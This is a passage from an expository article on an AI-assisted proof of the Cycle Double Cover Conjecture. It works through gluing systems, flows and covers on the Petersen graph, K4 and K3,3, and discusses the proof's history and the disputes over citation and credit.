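From here on we use only the flow and forget the pentagons. At u_i we take a to be the edge u_{i−1}u_i, b the spoke and c the edge u_i u_{i+1}. At w_i we take a to be w_i w_{i+2}, b the spoke and c the edge w_i w_{i+3}. With the values in this order, the sums at the ten vertices are:

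| i | Sum at u_i | Sum at w_i |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 001 + 011 + 010 = 000 | 101 + 011 + 110 = 000 |
| 1 | 010 + 001 + 011 = 000 | 111 + 001 + 110 = 000 |
| 2 | 011 + 111 + 100 = 000 | 010 + 111 + 101 = 000 |
| 3 | 100 + 001 + 101 = 000 | 110 + 001 + 111 = 000 |
| 4 | 101 + 100 + 001 = 000 | 110 + 100 + 010 = 000 |

### Solving for the translations

At every vertex, edge b is the spoke, and it is the only edge with a nonzero offset. That offset is the flow value of edge a. For the spoke u_i w_i, it is L_i at u_i and L_i + L_{i+3} at w_i, so the spoke's discrepancy is their sum, L_{i+3}. Every other edge has discrepancy 000.

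If we set all the translations to 000, each outer or inner edge therefore gets the same pair from the triangles at its two ends, but none of the five spokes does. On u0w0, for example, the triangle at u0 gives the pair {001, 010} and the triangle at w0 gives {101, 110}.

The gluing system has 15 vector equations, or 45 equations in bits. It also has 45 unknown bits, 30 in the translations and 15 in the ε_e. One solution has t = 000 at every outer vertex and t = L_{i+3} at w_i:

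| Vertex | w0 | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 100 | 101 | 001 | 010 | 011 |

The bit ε_e is 1 on the inner edges and 0 on all the others. There are three kinds of equation to check:

- On an outer edge, both translations and the discrepancy are 000.
- On the spoke u_i w_i, the translations add up to 000 + L_{i+3}, which is the discrepancy.
- On the inner edge w_i w_{i+2}, the translations are L_{i+3} and L_{i+5} = L_i. They add up to the flow value, which the term ε_e f(e) cancels, leaving 000.

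The translations follow this pattern because the translation at a vertex is the label that edges a and c share. At u_i, a and c are two outer edges, which both lie on the outer pentagon, and at w_i they are two inner edges, which both lie on the pentagon with label L_{i+3}.

### Reading off the pentagons

The solution gives the pair {000, L_i} to the outer edge u_{i−1}u_i, the pair {L_i, L_{i+1}} to the spoke u_i w_i, and the pair {L_i, L_{i+3}} to the inner edge w_i w_{i+2}. Collecting the edges that carry each label gives the cover:

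| Label | Cycle |
|---|---|
| 000 | u0–u1–u2–u3–u4 |
| 001 | u4–u0–w0–w2–w4 |
| 010 | u0–u1–w1–w3–w0 |
| 011 | u1–u2–w2–w4–w1 |
| 100 | u2–u3–w3–w0–w2 |
| 101 | u3–u4–w4–w1–w3 |

No edge carries the label 110 or 111. Each of the 15 pairs of the other six labels occurs on exactly one edge, so any two pentagons share exactly one edge.

The older fourfold construction takes seven even subgraphs C_r directly from the flow. For this flow, four are cycles of length nine and three are cycles of length eight, so none of them is one of these pentagons.

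### A second cover from the same flow

We designed the flow to produce the pentagons, but solving the equations without assuming any answer also gives another cover. We start with t = 000 at u0. Along each edge u_{i−1}u_i of the outer pentagon, the translation either stays the same or changes by L_i, and it must be 000 again when we return to u0. The vectors L_i that we add must therefore sum to 000, so the set of added vectors is either empty or one of {L_0, L_1, L_2}, {L_0, L_3, L_4} and {L_1, L_2, L_3, L_4}.

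In each case, the equation for the spoke leaves two choices for the translation at every inner vertex, and the equations for the inner edges restrict which choices can be combined. If we add none of the L_i, the only solution is the one above. If we add {L_0, L_1, L_2}, the translation at w0 is 100 or 111 and the one at w2 is 000 or 111. They must add up to 000 or 101, so both are 111. The translation at w4 is 010 or 110, but the edge w2w4 requires it to be 111 or 101, so there is no solution. The set {L_0, L_3, L_4} fails at the same edge.

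The last set gives a solution. The translations at u0 to u4 are 000, 010, 001, 101 and 000, and all five inner vertices have the translation 111. The labels now trace cycles of different lengths:

| Label | Cycle | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | u4–u0–u1–w1–w3–u3 | 6 |
| 001 | u4–u0–w0–w3–u3–u2–u1–w1–w4 | 9 |
| 010 | u0–u1–u2–w2–w0 | 5 |
| 101 | u2–u3–u4–w4–w2 | 5 |
| 111 | w0–w2–w4–w1–w3 | 5 |

The lengths add up to 30, twice the number of edges. This cover needs only five labels, the smallest number possible for a snark.

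With eight choices for the translation at u0, the system has 16 solutions in all, eight for each cover.

### Testing for a contradiction

Since the system has 16 solutions, the flow also has 16 annihilators. One of them is η_e = (f_2, f_1, 0), where f_1 and f_2 are the first two bits of f(e). This is the cross product of 001 with f(e), so it is 000 exactly on the three edges with flow value 001. The cross products give eight annihilators, and adding the family η′ below to each gives the other eight.

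| i | η on u_{i−1}u_i | η on u_i w_i | η on w_i w_{i+2} | η′ on u_{i−1}u_i | η′ on u_i w_i | η′ on w_i w_{i+2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 100 | 010 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 1 | 100 | 000 | 110 | 000 | 100 | 101 |
| 2 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 110 | 001 |
| 3 | 010 | 000 | 110 | 010 | 010 | 111 |
| 4 | 010 | 010 | 110 | 000 | 000 | 001 |

The ones in η select 16 of the 45 equations. Only two of these 16 have a right-hand side of 1, the equations for the first bit on the spoke u0w0 and the second bit on u4w4, so the sum modulo 2 is 0 = 0. If the discrepancy on u0w0 were 000 instead of 100, the same 16 equations would add up to 0 = 1.

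We can get this result from the parity lemma without examining the discrepancies. The three edges where η is 000 are u4u0, u1w1 and u3w3, and they touch six vertices. At the other four, u2, w0, w2 and w4, all three vectors are nonzero, so λ_v = 1. Four is even, so there is no contradiction. Geelen's version counts the edges between these four vertices and the other six. There are six (u1u2, u2u3, u0w0, u4w4, w3w0 and w4w1), again an even number.

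The family η′ is not a cross product, because it is 000 on five edges with five different flow values. All three of its vectors are nonzero at u2, w1, w2 and w3, again four vertices. On the right-hand side, the spokes u1w1 and u3w3 each contribute 1, and these cancel.

### A flow chosen without a cover in mind

The regular pattern in the first solution comes from our choice of flow, and most flows do not produce it. For a group with k elements, the Petersen graph has (k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4)(k² − 5k + 10) nowhere-zero flows. This is 0 for k = 4, as it must be for a snark, and 28,560 for k = 8. We can give the six pentagons different labels in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 ways. Adding any one of the 8 vectors to all six labels does not change the flow, so only 20,160 / 8 = 2,520 of the 28,560 flows produce this cover.

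OpenAI's lemma nevertheless guarantees a solution for all of them. To try a flow that does not come from a known cover, we can take any three even subgraphs that together contain every edge, and use them as the three bits:

- the first bit is 1 on the outer pentagon and on the cycle of inner edges
- the second bit is 1 on the cycle u1–u2–w2–w4–u4–u3–w3–w1
- the third bit is 1 on the pentagon u0–u1–w1–w3–w0.

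With the edges in the same order as before, the discrepancy of a spoke is the sum of the flow values on u_{i−1}u_i and w_i w_{i+2}, and all other discrepancies are 000.

| i | f(u_{i−1}u_i) | f(u_i w_i) | f(w_i w_{i+2}) | Discrepancy of the spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 001 | 100 | 000 |
| 1 | 101 | 011 | 111 | 010 |
| 2 | 110 | 010 | 110 | 000 |
| 3 | 100 | 010 | 101 | 001 |
| 4 | 110 | 010 | 100 | 010 |

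The flow value 100 now occurs on four edges, while 001, 011 and 111 occur on one each. Going round the outer pentagon as before leaves four cases, and two of them lead to solutions with t = 000 at u0:

| Vertex | u0 | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | w0 | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 000 | 000 | 110 | 110 | 000 | 000 | 010 | 100 | 101 | 010 |
| Second solution | 000 | 000 | 000 | 100 | 100 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 101 | 110 |

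On the spoke u3w3, for instance, the first solution gives 110 + 101 = 011. Adding the discrepancy 001 gives 010, which is the flow value, so the two ends agree, with ε_e = 1.

The first solution produces these five cycles:

| Label | Cycle | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | u0–u1–u2–w2–w0–w3–u3–u4 | 8 |
| 010 | u2–u3–w3–w1–w4–w2 | 6 |
| 100 | u4–u0–w0–w2–w4 | 5 |
| 101 | u0–u1–w1–w3–w0 | 5 |
| 110 | u1–u2–u3–u4–w4–w1 | 6 |

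The second solution also gives five cycles, with lengths 9, 6, 5, 5 and 5. The system's only other solutions come from adding the same vector to every translation, so this flow cannot produce the six pentagons.

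## The same construction as a surface, and why the labels have three bits

A double cover of a cubic graph is also a way of drawing the graph on a surface. Hušek and Šámal derive the gluing system from these drawings. Their version gives every unknown in the equations a geometric meaning. It works for labels with any number of bits, so it also shows why OpenAI's proof uses three.

### Gluing a disc to every cycle

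Gluing the rim of a disc to each cycle in a cycle double cover of a cubic graph produces a closed surface, with the graph drawn on it and the discs as its faces. Every edge lies on two cycles, so two discs meet along it. Three cycles pass through every vertex, one along each pair of its edges, so the corners of three discs fit together in a ring around the vertex.

The discs may not form a surface near a vertex of higher degree. In Carmesin's bowtie example, this happens at the middle vertex, because the four discs form two spheres that touch there.

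The number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces helps identify the surface. For the four triangles of K4 it is 4 − 6 + 4 = 2, so the surface is a sphere. For the three cycles of length four it is 4 − 6 + 3 = 1, so the surface is a projective plane, which we get from a disc by gluing each point of its rim to the opposite point. The six pentagons of the Petersen graph also form a projective plane, since 10 − 15 + 6 = 1.

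The same flow on the Petersen graph gave a second cover, with five cycles. Here the number is 0, so the surface is either a torus or a Klein bottle. It is a torus because we can direct the cycles so that the two cycles on every edge run in opposite directions:

- u4→u0→u1→w1→w3→u3→u4
- u0→u4→w4→w1→u1→u2→u3→w3→w0→u0
- u1→u0→w0→w2→u2→u1
- u4→u3→u2→w2→w4→u4
- w2→w0→w3→w1→w4→w2

A surface that allows such directions is orientable. The torus is orientable, but the Klein bottle and the projective plane are not. One flow can therefore produce two different surfaces.

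Not every drawing on a surface gives a double cover, because a face may run along the same edge twice. Ghanbari and Šámal (2025), in *Approximate cycle double cover*, call such an edge singular. The Cycle Double Cover Conjecture for cubic graphs is that every bridgeless cubic graph has a drawing with no singular edges in which every face is a disc. Before OpenAI's proof, Ghanbari and Šámal had shown that every bridgeless cubic graph with n vertices has a drawing with at most n/10 singular edges.

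We cannot always complete a cover from cycles that each belong to some cover. The first cover of the Petersen graph contains the outer pentagon and the second contains the inner one, but no cover contains both. If one did, each remaining cycle would have to use a spoke at every vertex it visits. It would therefore alternate between spokes and pentagon edges, and the pentagon edges would alternate between outer and inner, so its length would be a multiple of four. The Petersen graph has only ten vertices and no cycle of length four, so the length would be eight. But the remaining cycles must have 30 − 10 = 20 edges in total, and 20 is not a multiple of eight.

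### What the bits ε_e record

We now use the symmetric labels, with a vertex potential p_v at each vertex and the three edges at v arranged in a circle. We can picture this order as clockwise. The corner at v between two of the edges belongs to one face, and its label is p_v + f(e′), where e′ is the third edge. If e⁺_u is the edge that follows e at u, and e⁺_v the edge that follows e at v, the gluing system is

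p_u + p_v + ε_e f(e) = f(e⁺_u) + f(e⁺_v).

If we draw e = uv as a horizontal line with u on the left, each end has one corner above the line and one below it. The two faces along e must connect the corners at u to those at v. Either each face stays on its own side of e, or the two faces cross over in the middle.

If ε_e is 0, the equation becomes p_u + f(e⁺_u) = p_v + f(e⁺_v). The face that avoids e⁺_u at one end therefore has the same label as the face that avoids e⁺_v at the other. Going clockwise, e⁺_u lies below the line and e⁺_v above it, so the first corner is above and the second is below. The faces cross. If ε_e is 1, they stay on their own sides. (OpenAI's offsets start from the other label on edge c, so its bits differ from these on edges that are c at exactly one end.)

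K4 shows both cases. We draw vertices 1, 2 and 3 clockwise around the outside and vertex 4 in the middle, and use the clockwise order at every vertex. For the flow with six different values, we found the potentials 000, 110, 101 and 100. With these orders, the right-hand side is 111 on every edge, and every ε_e is 1. For example, on edge 12, 000 + 110 + 001 = 111. The faces don't cross on any edge, and we get the four triangles on a sphere. If we change all six bits to 0, the faces cross on every edge and become the three cycles of length four.

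These are the only two double covers of K4, because its cycles have length three or four and the lengths must add up to 12. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose the bits, so the other 62 give a drawing with a singular edge.

Ghanbari and Šámal (2026), in *Facial Diagrams and Cycle Double Cover*, call changing one such bit a twist. They point out that twists alone can turn any drawing of a cubic graph into any other. The three edges at a vertex have only two circular orders, and reversing the order has the same effect as twisting all three edges. One bit per edge is therefore enough to describe every drawing.

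But choosing the bits at random is unlikely to work. In their computer experiments, about two thirds of the edges in a random drawing were singular. The labels give a way to choose the bits. In a solution of the gluing system, the labels on the two sides of e differ by f(e), which is nonzero, so the two sides cannot belong to the same face.

### Covers and solutions correspond exactly

Every solution gives a double cover, and Hušek and Šámal prove that we can also go back. Their result holds for flows whose values are vectors of k bits, where k is at least two:

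Fix a circular order of the edges at every vertex of a cubic graph without loops. A nowhere-zero k-bit flow and a solution of its gluing system together give a list of 2^k even subgraphs, one for each k-bit vector, in which every edge occurs exactly twice. Every such list comes from exactly one flow and one solution.

Some of the even subgraphs may be empty. The first half is the earlier construction, in which the edges whose pairs contain s form the even subgraph with label s. This step works for any number of bits.

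For the second half, suppose we have such a list, and let f(e) be the sum of the labels of the two subgraphs that contain e. As with three bits, f is a nowhere-zero flow. It is never zero because the two labels on an edge are different, and it is a flow because every label at a vertex occurs twice there and cancels.

Next, let p_v be the sum of the three labels at v. Two of these labels belong to e and add up to f(e), so the one missing from e is p_v + f(e), just as in the symmetric labelling. The potential p_v therefore gives e the two labels it already has. The same is true at the other end of e, so some choice of the bits ε_e solves the equations.

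The cover uniquely determines f and p_v, because they are sums of its labels, and ε_e, because the two possible values of ε_e f(e) are different. This proves the correspondence.

With three bits, the construction can therefore produce every double cover made of at most eight even subgraphs. The regular flow on the Petersen graph is an example of the backward direction, since we obtained it by labelling six pentagons. Covers that need more than eight labels, such as the earlier one by nine cycles of length eight, require more bits. In a cubic graph with n vertices and no parallel edges, every cycle has at least three edges, and the lengths in a double cover add up to 3n, so there are at most n cycles. Therefore, k bits are enough to produce every double cover of the graph if 2^k ≥ n.

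Hušek and Šámal also show that two solutions give the same cycles exactly when their bits ε_e agree, because each bit determines how the faces continue from one end of its edge to the other. If two solutions with the same bits also belong to the same flow, adding their equations for an edge uv shows that the potentials at u and v change by the same vector from one solution to the other. In a connected graph, that vector is the same at every vertex, which is why every cover in our examples came from exactly eight solutions.

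### Two bits

With k = 2, a nowhere-zero flow on a cubic graph is a proper 3-edge-colouring. As with three-bit labels, every right-hand side is 0 if we list the colours in the same order at every vertex. Setting all the unknowns to 0 then gives the usual two-colour cycles.

Oum states Jaeger's results on small covers as an equivalence. A loopless cubic graph has a proper 3-edge-colouring exactly when it has a double cover by at most three even subgraphs, and exactly when it has one by at most four. The correspondence shortens the step from four subgraphs to a colouring. We label the subgraphs with different two-bit vectors and give each edge the sum of the labels of the two subgraphs containing it. These sums form a nowhere-zero two-bit flow, which is a 3-edge-colouring. For example, if the subgraphs are the four faces of the tetrahedron, edges 12 and 34 have no face in common, so between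 them they use all four labels. The labels add up to 00, so the two edges have the same flow value and get the same colour.

For a snark, there is no two-bit flow from which to set up the system.

According to Zhang, Tutte's 1949 paper contained versions of these results for orientable covers, in which the two cycles on each edge run in opposite directions. A cubic graph has an orientable cover by four even subgraphs exactly when it is 3-edge-colourable. It has an orientable cover by three even subgraphs exactly when it is bipartite, meaning that we can divide its vertices into two groups so that every edge joins one group to the other.

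The bits ε_e explain the condition for three subgraphs. In the cover by two-colour cycles, all the bits are 0. A cover is orientable exactly when we can reverse the order at some of the vertices so that every bit becomes 1. Each reversal changes the bits of the three edges at that vertex, so every edge must have exactly one end among the chosen vertices. This is possible only if the graph is bipartite. Conversely, Dénes Kőnig proved that every bipartite cubic graph has a 3-edge-colouring, and we can then make every bit 1 by reversing the order at all the vertices on one side of the bipartition. K4 is not bipartite, so its three cycles of length four form a non-orientable surface, the projective plane.

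### Where the proof breaks with four bits

The parity lemma needs three-bit labels because it requires exactly one nonzero vector to be orthogonal to two flow values x and y at a vertex. Among k-bit vectors, 2^(k−2) are orthogonal to both, including the zero vector, so exactly one is nonzero only when k = 3. The number of equations also equals the number of unknowns only when k = 3, because a graph with n vertices has 3nk/2 equations in bits and nk + 3n/2 unknown bits.

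| Bits k | Labels | Equations | Unknown bits | Nonzero vectors orthogonal to x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3n | 3.5n | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.5n | 4.5n | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 6n | 5.5n | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.5n | 6.5n | 7 |

With four-bit labels, the line in OpenAI's proof that begins "There is a unique nonzero dual vector" fails. At a vertex with flow values 1000, 0100 and 1100, for example, an annihilator can take the values 0010, 0001 and 0011. All three are nonzero, but λ_v is 0.

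The rest of the argument still works. If λ_v is 1, all three vectors at v are nonzero. The only exceptions to the parity lemma are therefore vertices like the one above, with three nonzero vectors and λ_v = 0. By the same degree count as before, the number of vertices with three nonzero vectors is even, so the right-hand sides add up to 1 exactly when the annihilator has an odd number of exceptional vertices. The gluing system can still have a solution with four bits, but only if every annihilator has an even number of exceptional vertices.

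### A flow on K3,3 with no solution

Hušek and Šámal construct flows that have an annihilator with a single exceptional vertex. The simplest case is K3,3, a nonplanar cubic graph with vertices 1, 2 and 3 in one group, vertices 4, 5 and 6 in the other, and an edge from each vertex to every vertex in the other group.

Let A be the cycle 1–4–2–5 and B the cycle 1–5–2–6. The first two bits of the flow come from a 3-edge-colouring, with 01 on edges 15, 24 and 36, 10 on edges 16, 25 and 34, and 11 on edges 14, 26 and 35. The third bit is 1 on the edges of A, and the fourth is 1 on the edges of B. Every value is nonzero because the first two bits are never both 0.

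For the annihilator, we set the first two bits to 0 everywhere. The third bit is 1 on the cycle 1–5–3–6, and the fourth is 1 on the cycle 1–4–3–5. These vectors sum to 0000 at every vertex because each bit comes from a cycle. They are also orthogonal to the flow values. The only edge that A shares with 1–5–3–6 is 15, which is also the only edge that B shares with 1–4–3–5. On that edge the dot product is 1 + 1 = 0, and on every other edge all the terms are 0.

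To calculate the right-hand sides d_e, we order the edges at each vertex by their other ends, as 4, 5, 6 or 1, 2, 3.

| Edge | f(e) | η_e | d_e | η_e·d_e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1110 | 0001 | 0001 | 1 |
| 15 | 0111 | 0011 | 0010 | 1 |
| 16 | 1001 | 0010 | 0011 | 1 |
| 24 | 0110 | 0000 | 0011 | 0 |
| 25 | 1011 | 0000 | 0001 | 0 |
| 26 | 1101 | 0000 | 0010 | 0 |
| 34 | 1000 | 0001 | 0010 | 0 |
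| 35 | 1100 | 0011 | 0011 | 0 |
| 36 | 0100 | 0010 | 0001 | 0 |

The last column contains three ones, so the selected equations add up to 0 = 1, and the system has no solution. Only vertices 1 and 3 have three nonzero vectors. At vertex 1, λ is 0011·1110 = 1, as the parity lemma requires. At vertex 3, λ is 0011·1000 = 0, so vertex 3 is the one exceptional vertex.

We can also prove directly that no faces fit this flow. Suppose some did, and call the last two bits of each label its ending. The flow values at vertex 3 all end in 00, so the labels of the three faces there have the same ending, r. Both labels of edge 34 therefore end in r. Edge 14 shares one label with edge 34 at vertex 4, so it has a label ending in r. Its other label has a different ending, because f(14) does not end in 00. In the same way, edges 15 and 16 each have exactly one label ending in r. Labels ending in r therefore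 occur three times in total at vertex 1. But every label at a vertex occurs on exactly two of its edges, so the total must be even, which is a contradiction.

### A test for planarity

This construction extends to every nonplanar cubic graph. By Kuratowski's theorem, every nonplanar graph contains a subdivision of K3,3 or of K5, which has five vertices and an edge between every two. The vertices of K5 have degree four, so a cubic graph cannot contain a subdivision of K5, and a nonplanar cubic graph must therefore contain a subdivision of K3,3.

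We take any nowhere-zero flow on the whole graph and add two bits that mark the cycles corresponding to A and B. The argument with the endings works as before. A vertex in the middle of a subdivided edge has a third edge outside both cycles, so its flow value ends in 00. The two path edges at that vertex must therefore have the same pair of endings, so the pair stays the same along the whole path.

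The new flow has two more bits than the original. A 3-edge-colourable graph has a two-bit flow, so four bits are enough for a flow without a solution. Every other bridgeless cubic graph has a three-bit flow, so five bits are enough.

For planar graphs, the system always has a solution, however many bits the flow has. The edges where a given bit of the flow is 1 form an even subgraph. A closed curve in the plane that avoids the vertices crosses this subgraph an even number of times, so we can give every face a 0 or a 1 that changes exactly when we cross one of these edges. Doing this for each of the k bits gives every face a k-bit label, and the labels on the two sides of an edge e differ by f(e). The borders of the faces therefore form a labelled double cover whose flow is f, and by the correspondence it comes from a solution. With two bits, this is the classical way to turn a 3-edge-colouring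 of a planar cubic graph into a 4-colouring of its faces.

On a torus, a closed curve can cross a cycle just once, so we cannot always label the faces in this way. Hušek and Šámal prove the planar case algebraically, using Saunders Mac Lane's theorem that a graph is planar exactly when some basis of its even subgraphs uses every edge at most twice. Together, the two cases give a test:

**Planarity theorem.** A 2-edge-connected cubic graph is planar if and only if the gluing system has a solution for every nowhere-zero five-bit flow. If the graph is 3-edge-colourable, it is enough to check four-bit flows.

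The system has a solution for every three-bit flow, so these flows can't be used to tell planar graphs from others. Three is therefore the only number of bits for which every bridgeless cubic graph has a nowhere-zero flow and every such flow leads to a double cover.

Hušek and Šámal's experiments suggest that four bits are enough for the test on every cubic graph, but they could not prove this for snarks, where adding two bits to a three-bit flow gives five.

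We can confirm by hand that the Petersen graph has a nowhere-zero four-bit flow without a solution. The first two bits may both be 0 on an edge of A or B, since the last two bits are not both 0 there. Let the first bit be 1 on all the edges except the spokes, and let the second be 1 on all the edges except u0w0, u1u2, u3u4, w1w3 and w2w4. Both sets are even subgraphs, because each leaves out exactly one edge at every vertex. The only edge missing from both is the spoke u0w0. The Petersen graph is not planar, so it contains a subdivision of K3,3, and its symmetries can move any edge to any other, so some such subdivision contains u0w0. We can number the vertices of K3,3 so that u0w0 lies on A or B. Adding the bits for A and B as the last two bits then gives the flow.

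## What was new in the proof and how it was checked

Most of the proof is old. By the mid-1980s, mathematicians had the reduction to cubic graphs, the three-bit flow, and several ways of getting even subgraphs from a flow or a colouring. The new part is the step from an arbitrary three-bit flow to label pairs that agree along every edge, and the proof that this step always succeeds.

| Date | Ingredient | Credited to |
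|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Double covers of 3-edge-coloured cubic graphs | Tutte |
| 1954 | Equivalence of group flows and integer flows | Tutte |
| 1975–1976 | A nowhere-zero Γ-flow on every bridgeless graph | Kilpatrick and Jaeger |
| 1983 | Even subgraphs from a Γ-flow that cover every edge four times | Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger |
| 1985 | Reduction to cubic graphs | Jaeger's survey |
| 2026 | Label pairs from any nowhere-zero Γ-flow on a cubic graph | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |

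OpenAI cites earlier work for the reduction and the flow, and proves only the two lemmas. The first lemma, which turns label pairs into cycles, contains little that is new, since numbering the cycles of a double cover gives each edge a pair of labels. The new mathematics takes up about a page and consists of the triangles at the vertices, the gluing system and the proof that that system has a solution.

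### Tutte's theorems of 1949

The oldest ingredient comes from a paper in which Tutte proved that a cubic graph has an orientable cover by four even subgraphs exactly when it is 3-edge-colourable, and by three exactly when it is bipartite.

Zhang also expresses both conditions as flows. A cubic graph is 3-edge-colourable exactly when it has a nowhere-zero 4-flow, and bipartite exactly when it has a nowhere-zero 3-flow. To see why a 3-flow makes the graph bipartite, take the flow values modulo 3 and reverse every edge with the value 2, so that all the values become 1. At each vertex, the number of outgoing edges minus the number of incoming edges is then a multiple of 3. Since each vertex has three edges, they all go out or all come in, so every edge joins a vertex of one kind to a vertex of the other. Conversely, directing all the edges of a bipartite cubic graph from one side to the other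 and giving them the value 1 produces such a flow.

A short calculation turns a 3-edge-colouring into an orientable cover by four even subgraphs. We fix a direction for every edge and choose a direction round each of the two-colour cycles. Let h1 be 1 on the edges that the red–blue cycles follow forwards, −1 on those they follow backwards and 0 on the green edges. We define h2 for the red–green cycles and h3 for the blue–green cycles in the same way. All three are integer flows, and exactly two of them are nonzero on each edge. Now let

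- g1 = (h1 + h2 + h3)/2
- g2 = (h1 − h2 − h3)/2
- g3 = (−h1 + h2 − h3)/2
- g4 = (−h1 − h2 + h3)/2.

On every edge, one of these four flows is 1, one is −1 and the other two are 0. For example, if h1 = h2 = 1 and h3 = 0, then g1 = 1 and g4 = −1. The edges where g1 is nonzero form an even subgraph, and the signs of g1 give directions for its cycles. The same is true of the other three flows. Every edge lies in two of the four subgraphs, and their cycles pass through it once in each direction.

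In K4, we can direct each edge from its lower-numbered end to its higher-numbered end, and direct the three cycles of length four as 1→2→4→3→1, 1→2→3→4→1 and 1→3→2→4→1.

| Edge | h1, h2, h3 | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 13 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 14 | 0, −1, −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 | 0, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 24 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
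| 34 | −1, 1, 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column for g1 gives the triangle 1→2→4→1, and the other columns give 1→4→3→1, 2→3→4→2 and 1→3→2→1. The calculation turns the three cycles on a projective plane into the four faces of a tetrahedron. It needs a colouring, so it doesn't work for snarks, which don't have one.

### What the right-hand side adds

Hušek and Šámal trace OpenAI's technique back to this paper by Tutte. Covers from two-bit flows are solutions of the gluing system in a special case where every right-hand side can be zero. In their view, the key novelty of OpenAI's approach is that it allows other right-hand sides.

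For a snark, no choice of circular orders makes every right-hand side zero. If the right-hand side for an edge e is 000, the edges that follow e at its two ends have the same flow value. The two vertices then share two flow values, and therefore also the third, which is the sum of the other two. If this were true of every edge, each component of the graph would have only three flow values, and the flow would be a 3-edge-colouring, which a snark does not have. The right-hand sides can therefore all be zero only for graphs that Tutte could already cover. For snarks, some right-hand sides are nonzero, so the system no longer has an obvious solution.

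Hušek and Šámal say the hard part is determining whether the equations have a solution. Kintali, whose paper gives nearly the same proof, describes the theorem that a solution always exists as his main new result. The equations would have been of little use without this theorem, and its proof takes up most of OpenAI's second page.

Kintali worked on the problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He gave Codex a four-stage strategy and asked it to apply this to open problems related to the conjecture, of which it listed eight. Over many rounds, he then supplied ideas from graph theory, had Codex work through examples and asked it to repair gaps. OpenAI announced its own proof in the same week. The two papers make some of the same arbitrary choices. Both give the offset x to the edge b and 000 to the other two edges, and both use the letters g, d and λ for the same quantities. OpenAI also used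 Codex for its write-up, which may explain the shared notation. Kintali's paper is only weak evidence that a second search would have found the new step independently, because it cites OpenAI's paper.

### Bloom's objection

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, assessed the proof in posts on X that The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* quotes at length. He called it "a very nice proof", short and elementary, that could have been found in the 1980s. He objected to how OpenAI's paper handled credit, because he traced the core ideas back at least to the 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper does not mention. A reader of only OpenAI's paper might therefore think the AI had invented the whole strategy.

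He is right about the omission. OpenAI's ten references include Jaeger's 1976 paper on flows and his 1985 survey, but not the 1983 paper. Tutte's 1949 paper is also missing. OpenAI credits Szekeres with the double cover of 3-edge-coloured graphs, although Tutte had published a version of it 24 years earlier. OpenAI does cite Tutte's letter to Fleischner, in which Tutte says he proved this in the 1949 paper.

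How much of the proof was already in the 1983 paper is a separate question, which we can answer by comparing the two constructions:

| Step | 1983 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A nowhere-zero Γ-flow f | The same |
| Graphs | All bridgeless graphs | Cubic graphs, after a reduction |
| Even subgraphs | C_r for each of the seven nonzero vectors r | M_s for each of the eight vectors s |
| When an edge e belongs | r·f(e) = 1 | s is one of the two labels of e |
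| What decides this | The flow value of e alone | The flow value and the translations at the ends of e |
| Equations to solve | None | The gluing system |
| Times each edge is covered | Four | Two |

The first row and the general plan are the same in both constructions: start with the flow, use the vectors of Γ to name even subgraphs, and count how many of them contain each edge. The translations and the gluing system have no counterpart in the older construction. They make the proof work for snarks, where no selection of the subgraphs C_r covers every edge exactly twice.

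The old cover can also be recovered from the new one. The two labels of an edge e differ by f(e), so r·f(e) = 1 exactly when one label has dot product 1 with r and the other has dot product 0. C_r therefore consists of the edges that lie in exactly one of the four subgraphs M_s with r·s = 1. In the cover of the Petersen graph by six pentagons, for example, any two pentagons share one edge. Depending on r, two, three or four of the pentagons have a label with r·s = 1. Removing the shared edges leaves 10 − 2 = 8, 15 − 6 = 9 or 20 − 12 = 8 edges, which explains why the cycles C_r for that flow had lengths eight and nine. A formula is enough to get the C_r from the M_s, but going from the C_r back to the M_s requires the translations, and nobody had found a way to do that for every flow.

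Bloom did not claim that the 1983 paper contained this step. He assumed that earlier papers had strongly influenced the proof, because a model usually begins by finding and reading everything related to a problem. This is plausible, but neither OpenAI's paper nor its prompt records what the agents read. The case for citing the 1983 paper doesn't depend on whether the agents read it, because mathematicians normally cite the closest earlier method even if they found their own without it.

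The same complaint came up in August, when OpenAI announced ten more results by a newer model, Astra. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results relied on recent ideas without proper credit. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognised an argument about packing balls in high dimensions from a 2016 paper he co-wrote. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was less critical of the second result, in group theory. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit others in the paper, and he blamed the publicity around it. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the usual standards for human mathematicians and would make small updates. It also corrected its announcement, which had claimed that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade.

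### Why nobody found it earlier

Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton University, told Scientific American that the conjecture had received considerable attention over the years and that "surprisingly, the proof is short". He called the result another impressive example of how AI tools are changing mathematical research.

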